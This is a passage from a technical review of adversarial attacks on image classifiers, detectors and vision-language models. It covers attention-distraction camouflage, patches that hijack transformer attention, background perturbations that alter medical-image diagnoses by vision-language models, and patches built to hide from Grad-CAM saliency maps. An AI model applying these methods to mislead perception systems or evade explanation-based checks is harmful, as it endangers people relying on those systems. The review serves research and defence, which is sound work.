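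The loss does not take the car's position into account. A 20-pixel region scores 0.225 whether it lies on the car or on the road beside it, so a texture that moved all the heat onto the road would not improve the score. The formula rewards maps that are fragmented or have low values, although Wang, Liu and colleagues describe the aim as moving attention from the target to other regions.

Averaging over regions also means that the loss can fall when total heat rises. If a single pixel elsewhere rises to 0.9 while the original region stays unchanged, the loss falls from 0.225 to 0.117. The optimiser probably can't exploit this directly, because $K$ and $N_k$ are whole-number counts with no useful gradient. Each step would then lower the loss only by reducing the heat of the hot pixels, and a region would split when the pixels connecting its parts dropped below the threshold. In that case, DAS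 works much like the suppress loss tested alongside AoA, which dims the true-class map regardless of location.

### Paint that people might accept

To keep the paint natural, the attacker starts from a picture that could plausibly appear on a car, such as a smiling-face sticker, and penalises changes to it. Let $T_0$ be the texture with the original sticker, $T_{\text{adv}}$ the altered texture, and $E$ a mask that equals 1 on the sticker's edges and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is

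$$L_e = \left\|(\beta E + 1) \odot (T_{\text{adv}} - T_0)\right\|_2^2.$$

With $\beta = 8$, a change of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.01 at an ordinary pixel and $(9 \times 0.1)^2 = 0.81$ on an edge. This strongly pushes the optimiser to preserve the outline of the face and change other pixels instead. A further loss, $L_s$, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. DAS minimises $L_d + \lambda(L_e + L_s)$, where a larger $\lambda$ gives more natural paint and a weaker attack. Unlike the dual-perturbation attack of Tong and colleagues, DAS does not model where people look.

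The group ran naturalness studies with 106 people in 2021 and 165 people in 2024. In the 2024 study, DAS averaged 4.22 on a scale from 1 to 10, the highest of nine camouflages. AdvCam, the best attack from another group, scored 3.97. Even the highest score was below the middle of the scale, so the result is hardly evidence that the paint looks normal. The study also didn't include an unpainted car or the untouched sticker for comparison.

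### Results in the simulator

Wang, Liu and colleagues placed the car at 155 points in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and took 100 images at each. They used 12,500 for training and 3,000 for testing. ImageNet divides cars into several types, so they counted six labels, including taxi, jeep and limousine, as correct.

In the 2021 comparison, DAS lowered the accuracy of ResNet-152 from 73.5% to 32.5%, while the next best attack lowered it to 35.3%. The 2024 comparison adds newer attacks and, more usefully, a car with the smiling face before any optimisation. The table gives accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

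| Network | Plain car | Untouched smiling face | DAS | Best attack by another group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 40.6% | 58.0% | 30.2% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 73.5% | 55.0% | 32.5% | 33.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 60.2% | 51.0% | 32.2% | 38.4% |
| DenseNet | 71.9% | 75.4% | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| Inception v3 | 74.4% | 62.2% | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 64.8% | 72.8% | 59.1% | 44.6% |

On ResNet-152, the unoptimised sticker accounts for 18.5 points of the 41-point fall in accuracy. On VGG-19, DenseNet and GoogLeNet, the unoptimised sticker made the car easier to recognise, so the optimisation must have caused the fall. DAS was weak on GoogLeNet, where an ordinary, unoptimised camouflage pattern lowered accuracy slightly more, to 57.3%.

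DAS beats every rival on the other five networks, but mostly by small margins and in a comparison that favours it. Most of the rival attacks originally targeted object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it, and some are meant to cover the whole car. For the comparison, Wang, Liu and colleagues adapted them to classifiers and restricted them to the parts of the car that DAS paints.

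### Drawing attention to the wrong class

An ablation removes parts of a method to find out what each contributes. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues' summary of the 2021 ablation, $L_d$ mainly helps the attack transfer and $L_e$ mainly makes it look natural. Optimising the map therefore helps to fool other networks but, as with AoA, it may do so by weakening the correct class instead of moving attention.

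The 2024 version of the attack, called TA2, adds a loss for the map $S_c$ of a wrong class $c$, the class that the classifier assigns to the sticker itself. With a mask $m$ that equals 1 on the painted region, the new loss is

$$L_l = \log \sum (1 - m) \odot S_c - \log \sum m \odot S_c.$$

If the wrong-class map has 6 units of heat off the paint and 2 on it, the loss is $\log 3 = 1.10$. Swapping those amounts lowers the loss to −1.10. The attacker therefore tries to draw heat that supports the wrong label onto the car.

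The wrong-class term, $L_l$, worked better than the distraction term, $L_d$, on all six networks. Average accuracy fell by 22.7 points with $L_d$, by 25.7 with $L_l$ and by 27.2 with both, so adding distraction to the wrong-class term lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points more. Wang, Liu and colleagues comment that attracting attention is easier than distracting it. A simpler reading is that giving the classifier evidence for another label helps the attack, and that this evidence can be on the object itself.

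The camouflage transferred less well to vision transformers, changing a correct label on 29.5% of images on average, compared with 47.6% for the convolutional networks. This is consistent with the idea that networks of different types share less attention. However, all the camouflage was made using a convolutional surrogate, and the transformers may simply be more robust to it.

### Photographs of a toy car

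For the physical test, the group printed the DAS camouflage and stuck it to a toy car. In 2021 they took 144 photographs. Inception v3 recognised the plain car in 58.3% of them and the camouflaged car in 31.9%, or 38 fewer photographs. DenseNet's accuracy fell from 46.5% to 34.0%, and DAS beat the best rival attack on that model by about three photographs.

The 2024 test used 96 new photographs for each camouflage, so one photograph is worth about one percentage point.

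| Network | Plain toy car | DAS | Best attack by another group | TA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 60.4% | 40.6% | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 20.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 58.3% | 36.5% | 28.1% | 21.9% |
| DenseNet | 61.5% | 46.9% | 42.7% | 36.5% |
| Inception v3 | 57.3% | 39.6% | 47.9% | 38.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 61.5% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 46.9% |

DAS kept a clear lead over the other groups' attacks only on Inception v3. On DenseNet it fell behind, which suggests that the three-photograph lead of 2021 was due to chance. But the paint lowered accuracy on every network, so the attack still works to some extent after printing and photography.

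It is harder to say how much of that effect comes from the optimisation. The classifiers already failed on 38% to 50% of the photographs of the plain toy, so many other views were probably close to being misclassified. The physical test also left out the unoptimised smiling face, which had greatly reduced ResNet-152's accuracy in the simulator. Any large sticker might therefore have caused much of that network's fall in accuracy from 50% to 25%.

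Wang, Liu and colleagues also bought a Hikvision surveillance camera that detects vehicles, and report that the camouflage misled it from several angles indoors. They give examples but no success rate, and leave a test on a real vehicle to future work.

### The missing classification loss

The most informative comparison would replace $L_d$ with an ordinary classification loss and keep the DAS renderer, sticker, painted area and penalties the same. If the resulting paint fooled other networks equally well, the attention map would be unnecessary. The main text of the 2021 paper does not include this comparison, and neither does the 2024 ablation, which compares only losses on attention maps.

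Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) come closest in *FCA*, which attacks object detectors using the same simulated images. Their loss doesn't use an attention map. Minimizing it reduces the overlap between the predicted box and the car, the detector's confidence that the box contains an object, and the probability of the label "car". They compared their paint, which covers nearly all of the car's body, with the original DAS and with a version of DAS that covers the same area.

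| Detector | Plain car found | DAS | DAS, full coverage | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 92.1% | 72.6% | 60.5% | 32.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.0% | 62.1% | 51.4% | 34.0% |
| SSD | 81.5% | 68.8% | 49.9% | 28.7% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.2% | 70.2% | 52.1% | 30.8% |

When the two attacks cover equal areas, the one with the plain loss still hides the car far more often. This counts against attention being an especially good target, but the attacks differ in more than their loss. FCA starts from random noise and doesn't have to preserve a smiling face. It also uses a mask to insert the rendered car into the scene, whereas DAS adds pixel values together, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues say makes the optimisation harder.

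The ranking reversed when Wang, Liu and colleagues tested FCA on classifiers and confined it to part of the car. ResNet-152's accuracy was 49.9% under FCA and 32.5% under DAS. Each attack performs better under the conditions it was designed for, so we can't tell from the two comparisons what the attention map contributes.

DAS also did poorly in a later comparison on detectors by a different group. In *CNCA* (2024), the DAS car had an average precision of 0.723 over six detectors (lower means better hidden), compared with 0.650 for FCA and 0.504 for the best of the earlier attacks. *CNCA* attributes this to DAS's partial coverage of the car. That is probably part of the reason, but full coverage closed less than a third of the gap between DAS and FCA on YOLOv5.

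### Later attacks, and real signs

Some later camouflages do specify where attention should move. TPA, the attack introduced in *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2022), lowers attention on the vehicle and raises it on the background. The 2024 comparison included TPA. In the simulator, the six classifiers averaged 47.5% accuracy under TPA and 41.5% under DAS, and on the toy car the two averages were almost identical. Directing attention to the background brought no visible advantage, although TPA was designed for detectors rather than classifiers.

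*Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loss, $L_{\text{attn}} = A_f - 0.1 A_b$, where $A_f$ and $A_b$ are the average attention on the object and on the background. Suppose that the car fills the 20 hot pixels of the earlier 100-pixel map. The loss is 0.9, and breaking up the hot area within the car while keeping the same heat wouldn't change it. Moving all the heat to the background, which is distraction in the literal sense, would lower it to −0.0225. $L_d$ does the opposite, changing when the hot area is broken up but not when the heat moves to the background.

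However, Xie, Ruan and colleagues take the attention in this loss from DINOv2 rather than from the detector under attack. DINOv2 is a general-purpose image network, used here with an added layer trained to highlight foreground objects. The map therefore indicates where an object stands out, which may differ from what a particular detector uses to recognise it.

*Transferable Adversarial Camouflage Attacks with Multi-layer Topology Tuning for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) develops the connected regions of DAS into a graph that spans attention maps from several layers. In physical tests, its attack succeeded 56.3% of the time against Faster R-CNN, 48.5% against Mask R-CNN and 93.4% against Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. The abstract doesn't give the size of the vehicles.

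The size of the test object matters because a miniature changes the viewing distance, the printed detail and the way light falls on the paint. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) argues that tests on small printed cars are far from a realistic attack on a vehicle. Researchers still use scale models, including for attacks without an attention loss. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tested its camouflage on a 1:18 model and reports success rates of 66% to 73%, lower than in the simulator. Documented tests of attention-based paint on full-size cars remain hard to find.

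Road signs are flat and cheap, which makes them easier to test at full size. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) used Grad-CAM to choose where to place adversarial patches on images from a German collection of road-sign photographs. These patches consistently fooled the classifiers more often than patches of the same size placed randomly or in the centre. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM identifies a sensitive area, but a patch there may work by covering the sign's most useful features rather than by distracting the classifier. The study also used digital patches on existing photographs, so it did not test physical signs.

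*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a real 35 mph speed-limit sign with two printed bar-shaped patches covering about 19% of its surface. Four networks, each tested at four distances from 76 to 458 cm, recognised the sign in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 after training with the paper's defence. The patches came from RP2, an older attack that doesn't target attention maps, so the result is evidence that physical patches can make classifiers fail, but not that distraction is the cause.

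## Can an attack redirect the attention built into a model?

The attention built into some networks, unlike a saliency map, is part of the computation, so changing the attention weights changes the information that later layers receive. Redirecting this attention can cause an error directly, but showing that a particular attack works this way takes an experiment.

### Branches that resembled a bloodhound

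*Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early example called S3TA. A modified ResNet-152 first converts the image into a 28 × 28 grid with two vectors at each position: a key, used for matching, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. A second network, which has a memory, produces a query vector. Each position's score is the dot product of its key and the query. A softmax turns the 784 scores into weights that add up to 1, and S3TA uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. The second network uses this sum to update its memory and produce the next query. S3TA repeats this process for up to 16 rounds before it outputs a label. Each round uses four queries, one for each attention "head", and each head has its own map of weights.

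Zoran and colleagues trained S3TA on adversarial images and compared it with convolutional networks trained the same way. The table shows results for 1,000 steps of PGD towards a random wrong label, with a limit of 16/255. DENOISE is a convolutional network that removes noise from its feature maps.

| Network | PGD steps in training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Target label predicted |
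|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 70.7% | 29.5% | 55.8% |
| S3TA, 2 rounds | 10 | 72.3% | 34.0% | 50.4% |
| S3TA, 4 rounds | 10 | 72.5% | 38.0% | 47.5% |
| S3TA, 16 rounds | 10 | 72.5% | 38.7% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 30 | 63.6% | 36.2% | 41.4% |
| DENOISE | 30 | 66.0% | 43.4% | 32.5% |
| S3TA, 16 rounds | 30 | 64.6% | 46.1% | 24.9% |

Attention clearly helped. Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which more rounds of attention defend against stronger attacks. Most of the gain, however, came from the first four rounds. Going from 4 to 16 rounds added only 0.7 points of accuracy, and the attacker got the target label slightly more often. The defence also did much worse when any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. With the same limit and 200 steps, accuracy was 9.8% for S3TA and 7.5% for DENOISE.

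Zoran and colleagues examined S3TA's attention weights during an attack. In their example, the target label was "bloodhound". Some attention heads stayed on the main object, but others moved to a group of branches in the background. On close inspection, the perturbation had made the branches look a little like a bloodhound. They conclude that this drew attention away from the object and caused the wrong label.

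This is distraction in a more literal sense than any heat map of a convolutional network can show, but it is one image. The perturbation also did two things at once, because it moved attention to the branches and gave the branches features of the target class. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the correct label's lead over "bloodhound" is a weighted sum of what two regions contribute:

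| Attention weights | Contents of the regions | Object | Branches | Lead of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.9 × 2 | 0.1 × 0 | 1.8 |
| Attacked | Attacked | 0.2 × 2 | 0.8 × (−1) | −0.4 |
| Attacked | Original | 0.2 × 2 | 0.8 × 0 | 0.4 |
| Original | Attacked | 0.9 × 2 | 0.1 × (−1) | 1.7 |

The attack in this example needs both changes. Redirecting attention removes most of the original label's lead, but the label flips only because the branches now count as evidence for a bloodhound. An experimenter could use activation patching to make the same swaps in a real network, but the bloodhound example doesn't include such a test.

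### How one token can take most of the attention

Unlike S3TA, which takes its queries from a memory, a vision transformer takes them from the image itself, which is why its mechanism is called self-attention. The network cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and converts each one into a vector, or token. It adds a class token, which accumulates information over the layers, and computes the label from it. The network multiplies each of the 197 tokens by learned matrices to produce that token's query, key and value.

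Write $q_j$ for the query of token $j$, $k_i$ and $v_i$ for the key and value of token $i$, and $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors. The weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$, and the resulting output for token $j$, are

$$a_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_j \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_j = \sum_i a_{ji} v_i.$$

If all 197 scores are equal, each token gets 1/197 of the attention, or 0.5%. Raising one score quickly increases that token's share because the softmax uses exponentials. An increase of 5 makes the token's term $e^5$, or about 148, times as large as each of the other 196 terms, so its weight becomes 148/(148 + 196), or 43%.

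| Increase in one token's score | Weight of that token | Weight of each other token | Combined weight of an object that covers 40 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.51% | 20.3% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.49% | 19.7% |
| 5 | 43.1% | 0.29% | 11.6% |
| 8 | 93.8% | 0.03% | 1.3% |

An attacker who controls one corner patch, 0.5% of the image, could therefore remove almost all of the object's contribution to a head's output without changing any of the object's pixels. In a transformer, a patch's contents determine both what it contributes and how large its share of the output is. The ResNets discussed earlier give each position a fixed share because they average their last feature maps.

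An attacker generally has to influence several heads and layers, because taking over one head does not erase the object from the whole network. Each layer has several heads and adds their output to what the tokens already contain, so the class token keeps the evidence it gathered earlier.

### Attacking the scores

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one key can attract nearly every query. When the tokens' average is far from zero, the queries form one cluster and the keys form another. Moving a single key towards the queries then raises its score with almost all of them. For example, if $d$ is 64 and the average query has length 8, moving the key by 5 in the direction of the average query raises its average score by 5 × 8/√64 = 5. If the queries pointed evenly in all directions, the same move would lower as many scores as it raised.

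In simulations with random tokens, Lovisotto and colleagues found that the attacker needed a smaller perturbation when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors were longer, and when the tokens' average was further from zero. Trained transformers tend to meet these conditions. In the first layer of the transformer ViT-B, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, which is the most they can stretch a vector, was 0.8 before training and about 61 after.

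Ordinary PGD makes little use of this weakness. A patch can affect a head's output through the attention weights or through its value, and on the image that Lovisotto and colleagues examined, the gradient through the weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. The table above suggests that this is because small changes in score barely affect the weights. Starting from equal scores, raising a token's score by 0.1 increases its weight only from 0.51% to 0.56%, so the gradient there doesn't reflect that raising the score by 8 would increase the weight to 94%.

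Their attack, Attention-Fool, therefore adds a loss on the scores before the softmax. Let $B^{hl}_{ji}$ be the score between query $j$ and key $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and let $i^*$ be the token under the adversarial patch. With $n$ queries, the attacker makes the following quantity large:

$$L_{kq} = \log \sum_{h,l} \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j B^{hl}_{ji^*}\right).$$

The inner average measures how well the patch's key matches all the queries in one head. The outer part is a smooth maximum over the heads, so it favors very high scores in a few heads over moderate scores in all of them. For two heads, average scores of 0 and 2 give 2.13, while scores of 1 and 1 give 1.69, although the mean is the same. Lovisotto and colleagues first rescale the queries and keys so that scores from different heads are comparable. A second version of the loss, $L_{kq^*}$, counts only the class token's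 query.

They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16 × 16 patch in the top left corner, which covers exactly one token. DeiT is a vision transformer trained with a different recipe, and "384" marks networks that take larger images. The table gives accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The attention loss here is $L_{kq^*}$, added to the classification loss.

| Network | No patch | PGD | PGD + attention loss | PGD with momentum | PGD with momentum + attention loss |
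|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | – | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 11.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The attention loss strengthens the attack on every transformer in the table, but a better optimiser strengthens it about as much or more. On DeiT-B, adding momentum lowers accuracy by 19 points, while adding the attention loss lowers it by 2. Once the attack has momentum, the attention loss lowers accuracy by a further 11 points on ViT-B-384 and by less than 4 on the others. Most of these errors would therefore have happened without any term that targets attention. Distraction may still have contributed to them, since an ordinary patch may redirect attention too, but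 accuracy figures can't show whether it did.

A test on DETR comes closer to isolating the effect of attention. DETR is an object detector that feeds a convolutional network's features into a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64 × 64 patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner and ignored detections that mostly overlapped it. One version of the attack used only the attention loss on the first transformer layer, with no loss term for DETR's output. The scores below are average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, measured on 100 images.

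| DETR's convolutional part | No patch | Ordinary loss | Attention loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
| ResNet50, finer features | 54.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet101, finer features | 56.7 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

On the ResNet101 versions of DETR, an attack that targeted only attention made the model miss most objects elsewhere in the picture, and worked much better than one that targeted the output. On the two ResNet50 versions, the attention loss alone had no advantage with a 48 × 48 patch. These results are still strong evidence that an attack on attention can cause failures by itself. They are slightly weaker evidence that the attention weights alone are responsible, because optimising the patch also changes the value its token passes on.

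### Patch-Fool, and which architecture is weaker

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed a similar attack at about the same time. Their attention loss sums the post-softmax attention weights that all tokens give to the adversarial patch. They place the patch on the part of the original image that attracts the most attention.

As with the road-sign patches positioned using Grad-CAM, the patch may cover useful parts of the object, which makes the result harder to interpret as distraction. A patch in the corner usually leaves the object uncovered.

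Lovisotto and colleagues tested the Patch-Fool loss with their own optimiser and a patch fixed in the corner. Accuracy under attack was 17.5% on ViT-B and 52.9% on DeiT-B, compared with 3.1% and 16.8% for PGD with momentum and no attention loss. They attribute the difference to the softmax's small gradients. Because the test left out Patch-Fool's original optimiser and its choice of patch location, the result is evidence against the loss but not necessarily against the complete attack.

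Both groups report that transformers are weaker than convolutional networks against their patches. Some earlier studies found transformers more robust and credited their use of global or low-frequency features, while others found them at least as vulnerable, particularly after training on larger datasets. Perturbations built on convolutional networks often transfer poorly to transformers, but that doesn't settle which is more robust, because an attacker with white-box access can build the attack on the transformer itself.

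The disagreement seems to come largely from the kind of attack used. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the ranking of transformers and convolutional networks appeared to depend on how many pixels the attack changed within each patch and how strongly it changed them. A patch that fills exactly one token suits an attack on a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a patch in the centre could do more damage to a convolutional network than one in the corner.

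Training and image size also matter. ViT-B and DeiT-B have essentially the same design, but the strongest attack left one with 0.1% accuracy and the other with 13.1%. A 384 × 384 image has 577 tokens, so raising one score by 5 captures 20% of the attention, compared with 43% in the smaller images. This may partly explain why the attacks were less effective on larger images. Transformers are weaker against these patches, but the results vary so much among them that we can conclude little about the architecture in general.

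### Vision-language models in 2026

Recent attacks on built-in attention often target vision-language models, which produce text from an image and a text input. Many of these models use cross-attention, in which the queries come from words and the keys from image tokens, so the attention weights show how much each word draws on each part of the image.

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, present MedFocusLeak, an attack on models that interpret medical images. A segmentation program marks the area that matters for the diagnosis, and the attacker perturbs only patches in the background. If $A_{\text{fg}}$ and $A_{\text{bg}}$ are the total attention on the foreground and background, the attention loss is

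$$L_{\text{attn}} = \log A_{\text{fg}} - \log A_{\text{bg}}.$$

The loss in MedFocusLeak is the log of the ratio of attention on the foreground to attention on the background. It is log 4 = 1.39 when 80% of the attention is on the foreground and −1.39 when 20% is, so lowering it means shifting attention to the background. AoA also minimises a log ratio, but its ratio compares the heat maps of two classes and can fall without any heat moving to another part of the image.

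When Ghosh and colleagues removed the attention loss, the attack score fell from 0.74 to 0.55 on QwenVL and from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model assigned this score, which is higher for clinically plausible changes to the diagnosis. Distraction is a reasonable explanation, because the attention loss raises the score by a large amount and the attack doesn't change the pixels in the diagnostic area. But the attacker optimises attention on surrogate models, and a changed diagnosis isn't evidence of where the target model's attention went. It is also unclear which model supplies the attention map, because the named surrogates are versions of CLIP, which normally has no cross-attention.

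*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* does report where attention goes, using a model called Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper's attack, SAGA, perturbs the most attended region first and then moves on to others. The reasoning follows from the softmax. If the attack lowers the scores inside the hottest region $H$ and leaves all the others unchanged, every other token's weight grows by the same factor. A region $R$ with total attention $m_R$ then gains

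$$m'_R - m_R = m_R \, \frac{\Delta_H}{1 - m_H},$$

where $m_H$ is the original attention on the hottest region and $\Delta_H$ is the amount it loses. Suppose the hottest region has 50% of the attention, the next one 20% and the rest 30%. If the attack halves the first figure to 25%, the other two grow by half, to 30% and 45%.

The experiment divided the tokens into the hottest 10%, the next 10% and the remaining "cold" 80%. After the attack, the average weight in the hottest region fell by about half. The average gain in the next region was 2.47 times that in the cold region. The formula predicts a ratio of about 1.6, the ratio of the two regions' original averages, so something besides the softmax also favoured the next region. But these gains are per token, and the cold region is eight times larger than the next region, so it received about three quarters of the released attention. Overall,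 attention spread out more than it moved to a new place.

The correlation of 0.41 mentioned earlier, between predicted and actual changes, is puzzling. The paper describes both quantities as averages over everything outside the hottest region. Attention weights add up to 1, so whatever the hottest region loses must appear outside it, and the two averages should be identical. The actual calculation must have differed from the one described. The separate correlations for the next region (0.36) and the cold region (0.70) don't have this problem, and they support the formula as a rough description.

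Redirecting attention in this pattern accounts for only part of SAGA's success. Attacks on random regions also reduced attention on the hottest region, although most of that attention then went to cold regions. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, SAGA succeeded on 51.8% of images when it followed hot regions, 47.2% with random regions and 46.2% with cold ones. Moving between regions mattered more, with success across four models averaging 49% for the full sequence and 35% when the attack stayed on one hot region.

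An attack can also shift attention when the attacker's loss has no attention term. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) optimised a patch to disrupt a robot's movements. They found that in three steps of one task, the patch drew 28 to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the camera image, up from 1.7% without the patch.

### Which map, and does it explain the label?

Researchers often illustrate attacks on transformers with Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional feature maps. A transformer has no single equivalent of those maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each layer where a researcher could take the features, including the tokens before attention, the attention weights and the layer's final output. The researcher must also choose whether to weight the features by the class token's gradient or by the average gradient of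 the patch tokens. Over the 12 layers of ViT-B, these choices alone give 6 × 2 × 12 = 144 maps for one image and one class.

The choice can change the map completely. For a photograph of a terrier that ViT-B labelled correctly, some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from the last layer could be nearly blank when they used the patch tokens' gradients. The network computes the label from the class token alone, so changing a patch token at that point may not affect the class score.

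Wall and colleagues then examined 175 papers, from a limited set of venues, that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that they explicitly followed. Readers therefore often can't tell which method produced a map, though a missing citation doesn't make the map wrong.

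Heat maps from different papers on attention distraction can therefore be compared only if each paper specifies the layer, features and weighting. If two papers use different layers, one map may cover the object and the other the background even when the attacks work the same way. Comparing maps from before and after an attack is safer if the paper uses the same method for both images. Even then, another of the 144 maps might show a different shift, so a convincing result should hold for several of them.

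Reading the attention weights directly requires no gradients, but the researcher still has to choose a layer and either pick a head or average over all of them. In later layers, each token contains information from many others, so a large weight on the token for the top left corner doesn't necessarily mean the network is using the pixels there.

Attention weights also don't explain a prediction on their own, because their effect depends on the values they multiply. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value worth 0.1 to a class score contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value worth 5 contributes 0.5. A map of the weights would highlight the first token, although the second contributes more than five times as much. The DETR test is more informative than such a map because Lovisotto and colleagues changed the attention and measured the effect on the output.

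## Can an attack change the label and keep the saliency map from showing it?

An adversarial patch that changes a classifier's prediction usually shows up on the saliency map for the wrong label. In Subramanya and colleagues' tests on VGG19, an ordinary patch covered 8.2% of the image, but 76.3% of the Grad-CAM map's total value fell inside it, a share called the energy ratio. That is about nine times the 8.2% that a flat map would give, so anyone who looked at the map would know where the image had been altered.

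An attacker with white-box access can remove this clue by including the map in the loss. An explanation-hiding attack changes the label and controls the map at the same time. (Explanation-only attacks, such as the one in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, leave the label alone.)

### Adding the map to the patch's loss

Subramanya and colleagues started from the standard patch attack, which adjusts the patch contents $z$ until the altered image $\tilde{x}$ gets the target label $t$. They added one term to the loss, which the attacker tries to make small:

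$$\ell_{ce}(\tilde{x}; t) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \left(\hat{G}^t(\tilde{x}) \odot m\right)_{ij}.$$

The cross-entropy $\ell_{ce}$ falls as the target label becomes more probable. $\hat{G}^t$ is the Grad-CAM map for the target label, divided by its total so that it sums to 1. The mask $m$ keeps only the part of the map inside the patch, so the sum is the energy ratio. The attacker sets $\lambda$ to 0.05 and runs 750 steps similar to PGD, changing only the patch.

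Because the map is normalized to sum to 1, the attacker can lower the ratio either by reducing the patch's heat or by raising the heat elsewhere. Suppose that before normalization the patch has 8 units of heat and the rest of the image has 2, so the ratio is 80%. Cutting the patch's heat to 0.2 lowers the ratio to 9%, and so does leaving the patch at 8 and raising the rest to 80. A low ratio therefore shows only that the patch contributes little compared with the rest of the image, and the patch may still contribute a lot to the target score.

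The table compares ordinary patches with patches built using the extra term. GAIN is a VGG19 trained with object outlines so that its Grad-CAM maps would cover the objects more accurately.

| Network | Target label, ordinary patch | Target label, hidden patch | Energy ratio, ordinary patch | Energy ratio, hidden patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 77.9% | 76.3% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 90.3% | 61.9% | 8.2% |
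| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 93.6% | 71.3% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | 94.3% | 94.7% | 37.9% | 3.2% |

In every case, the patch was no brighter than it would be on a flat map. Training on outlines gave no protection, and hiding the patch on GAIN's maps didn't make the attack any less successful. GAIN's maps were better for ordinary photographs, but this evidently didn't carry over to images optimised against them.

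Hiding the patch reduced the attack's success more on VGG19. About 3% of the images kept their original label, and another 19% got a wrong label other than the target. Subramanya and colleagues attribute this to the greater difficulty of the attack, which seems right given their loss function. The map term is at most 0.05, but if the target isn't the top label, its probability is at most 0.5 and the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. Giving up the target label to hide the patch would therefore usually increase the loss. In most of these failures the search probably got stuck, and a longer or better search might succeed on some of the images.

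Hiding the patch from the saliency map also didn't make the attack less successful when any wrong label would do. The untargeted version stops lowering the original label's probability once it is below 1 in 1,000, and it suppresses the map of whichever label currently has the highest probability. The energy ratio fell from 50.9% to 2.6%, and almost no image kept its original label with either kind of patch. An untargeted attacker can choose whichever wrong label is easiest to hide, which may be why this version was so effective.

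A very dark corner could itself be suspicious, so Subramanya and colleagues built a patch for the top left corner that also increased the heat in the top right. The top left held 15.0% of the heat and the top right 7.6%, compared with 77.0% and 1.7% for an ordinary patch. The patch was still nearly twice as bright as it would be if the heat were spread evenly, but it no longer stood out. It produced the target label on 83.5% of images.

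### One patch for many images

Each of these patches was built for a single image. Subramanya and colleagues also trained one patch per class for the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC, the photograph collection used with GAIN, and tested them on images not used in training. The hidden patches had energy ratios of at most 3.7% for every class. They produced the target label more than 84% of the time for every class except "cow", where the rate was 34.3%.

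Some ordinary patches barely showed on the saliency map, although nobody had optimised them to stay off it. The patch for "bus" had an energy ratio of 0.0%, even though it produced its target label 92.6% of the time, and the patch for "plant" had a ratio of 1.1%. Ordinary patches usually light up on the map, but a defender who relied on this would miss some attacks that were not designed to evade it.

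The patches were less well hidden on occlusion maps. On GAIN, the share of the occlusion map inside the patch fell from 80.4% to 31.6%. Subramanya and colleagues count this large reduction as a successful transfer from Grad-CAM. But 31.6% is still almost four times the patch's share of the image area, so an analyst with an occlusion map would have a good chance of finding the patch.

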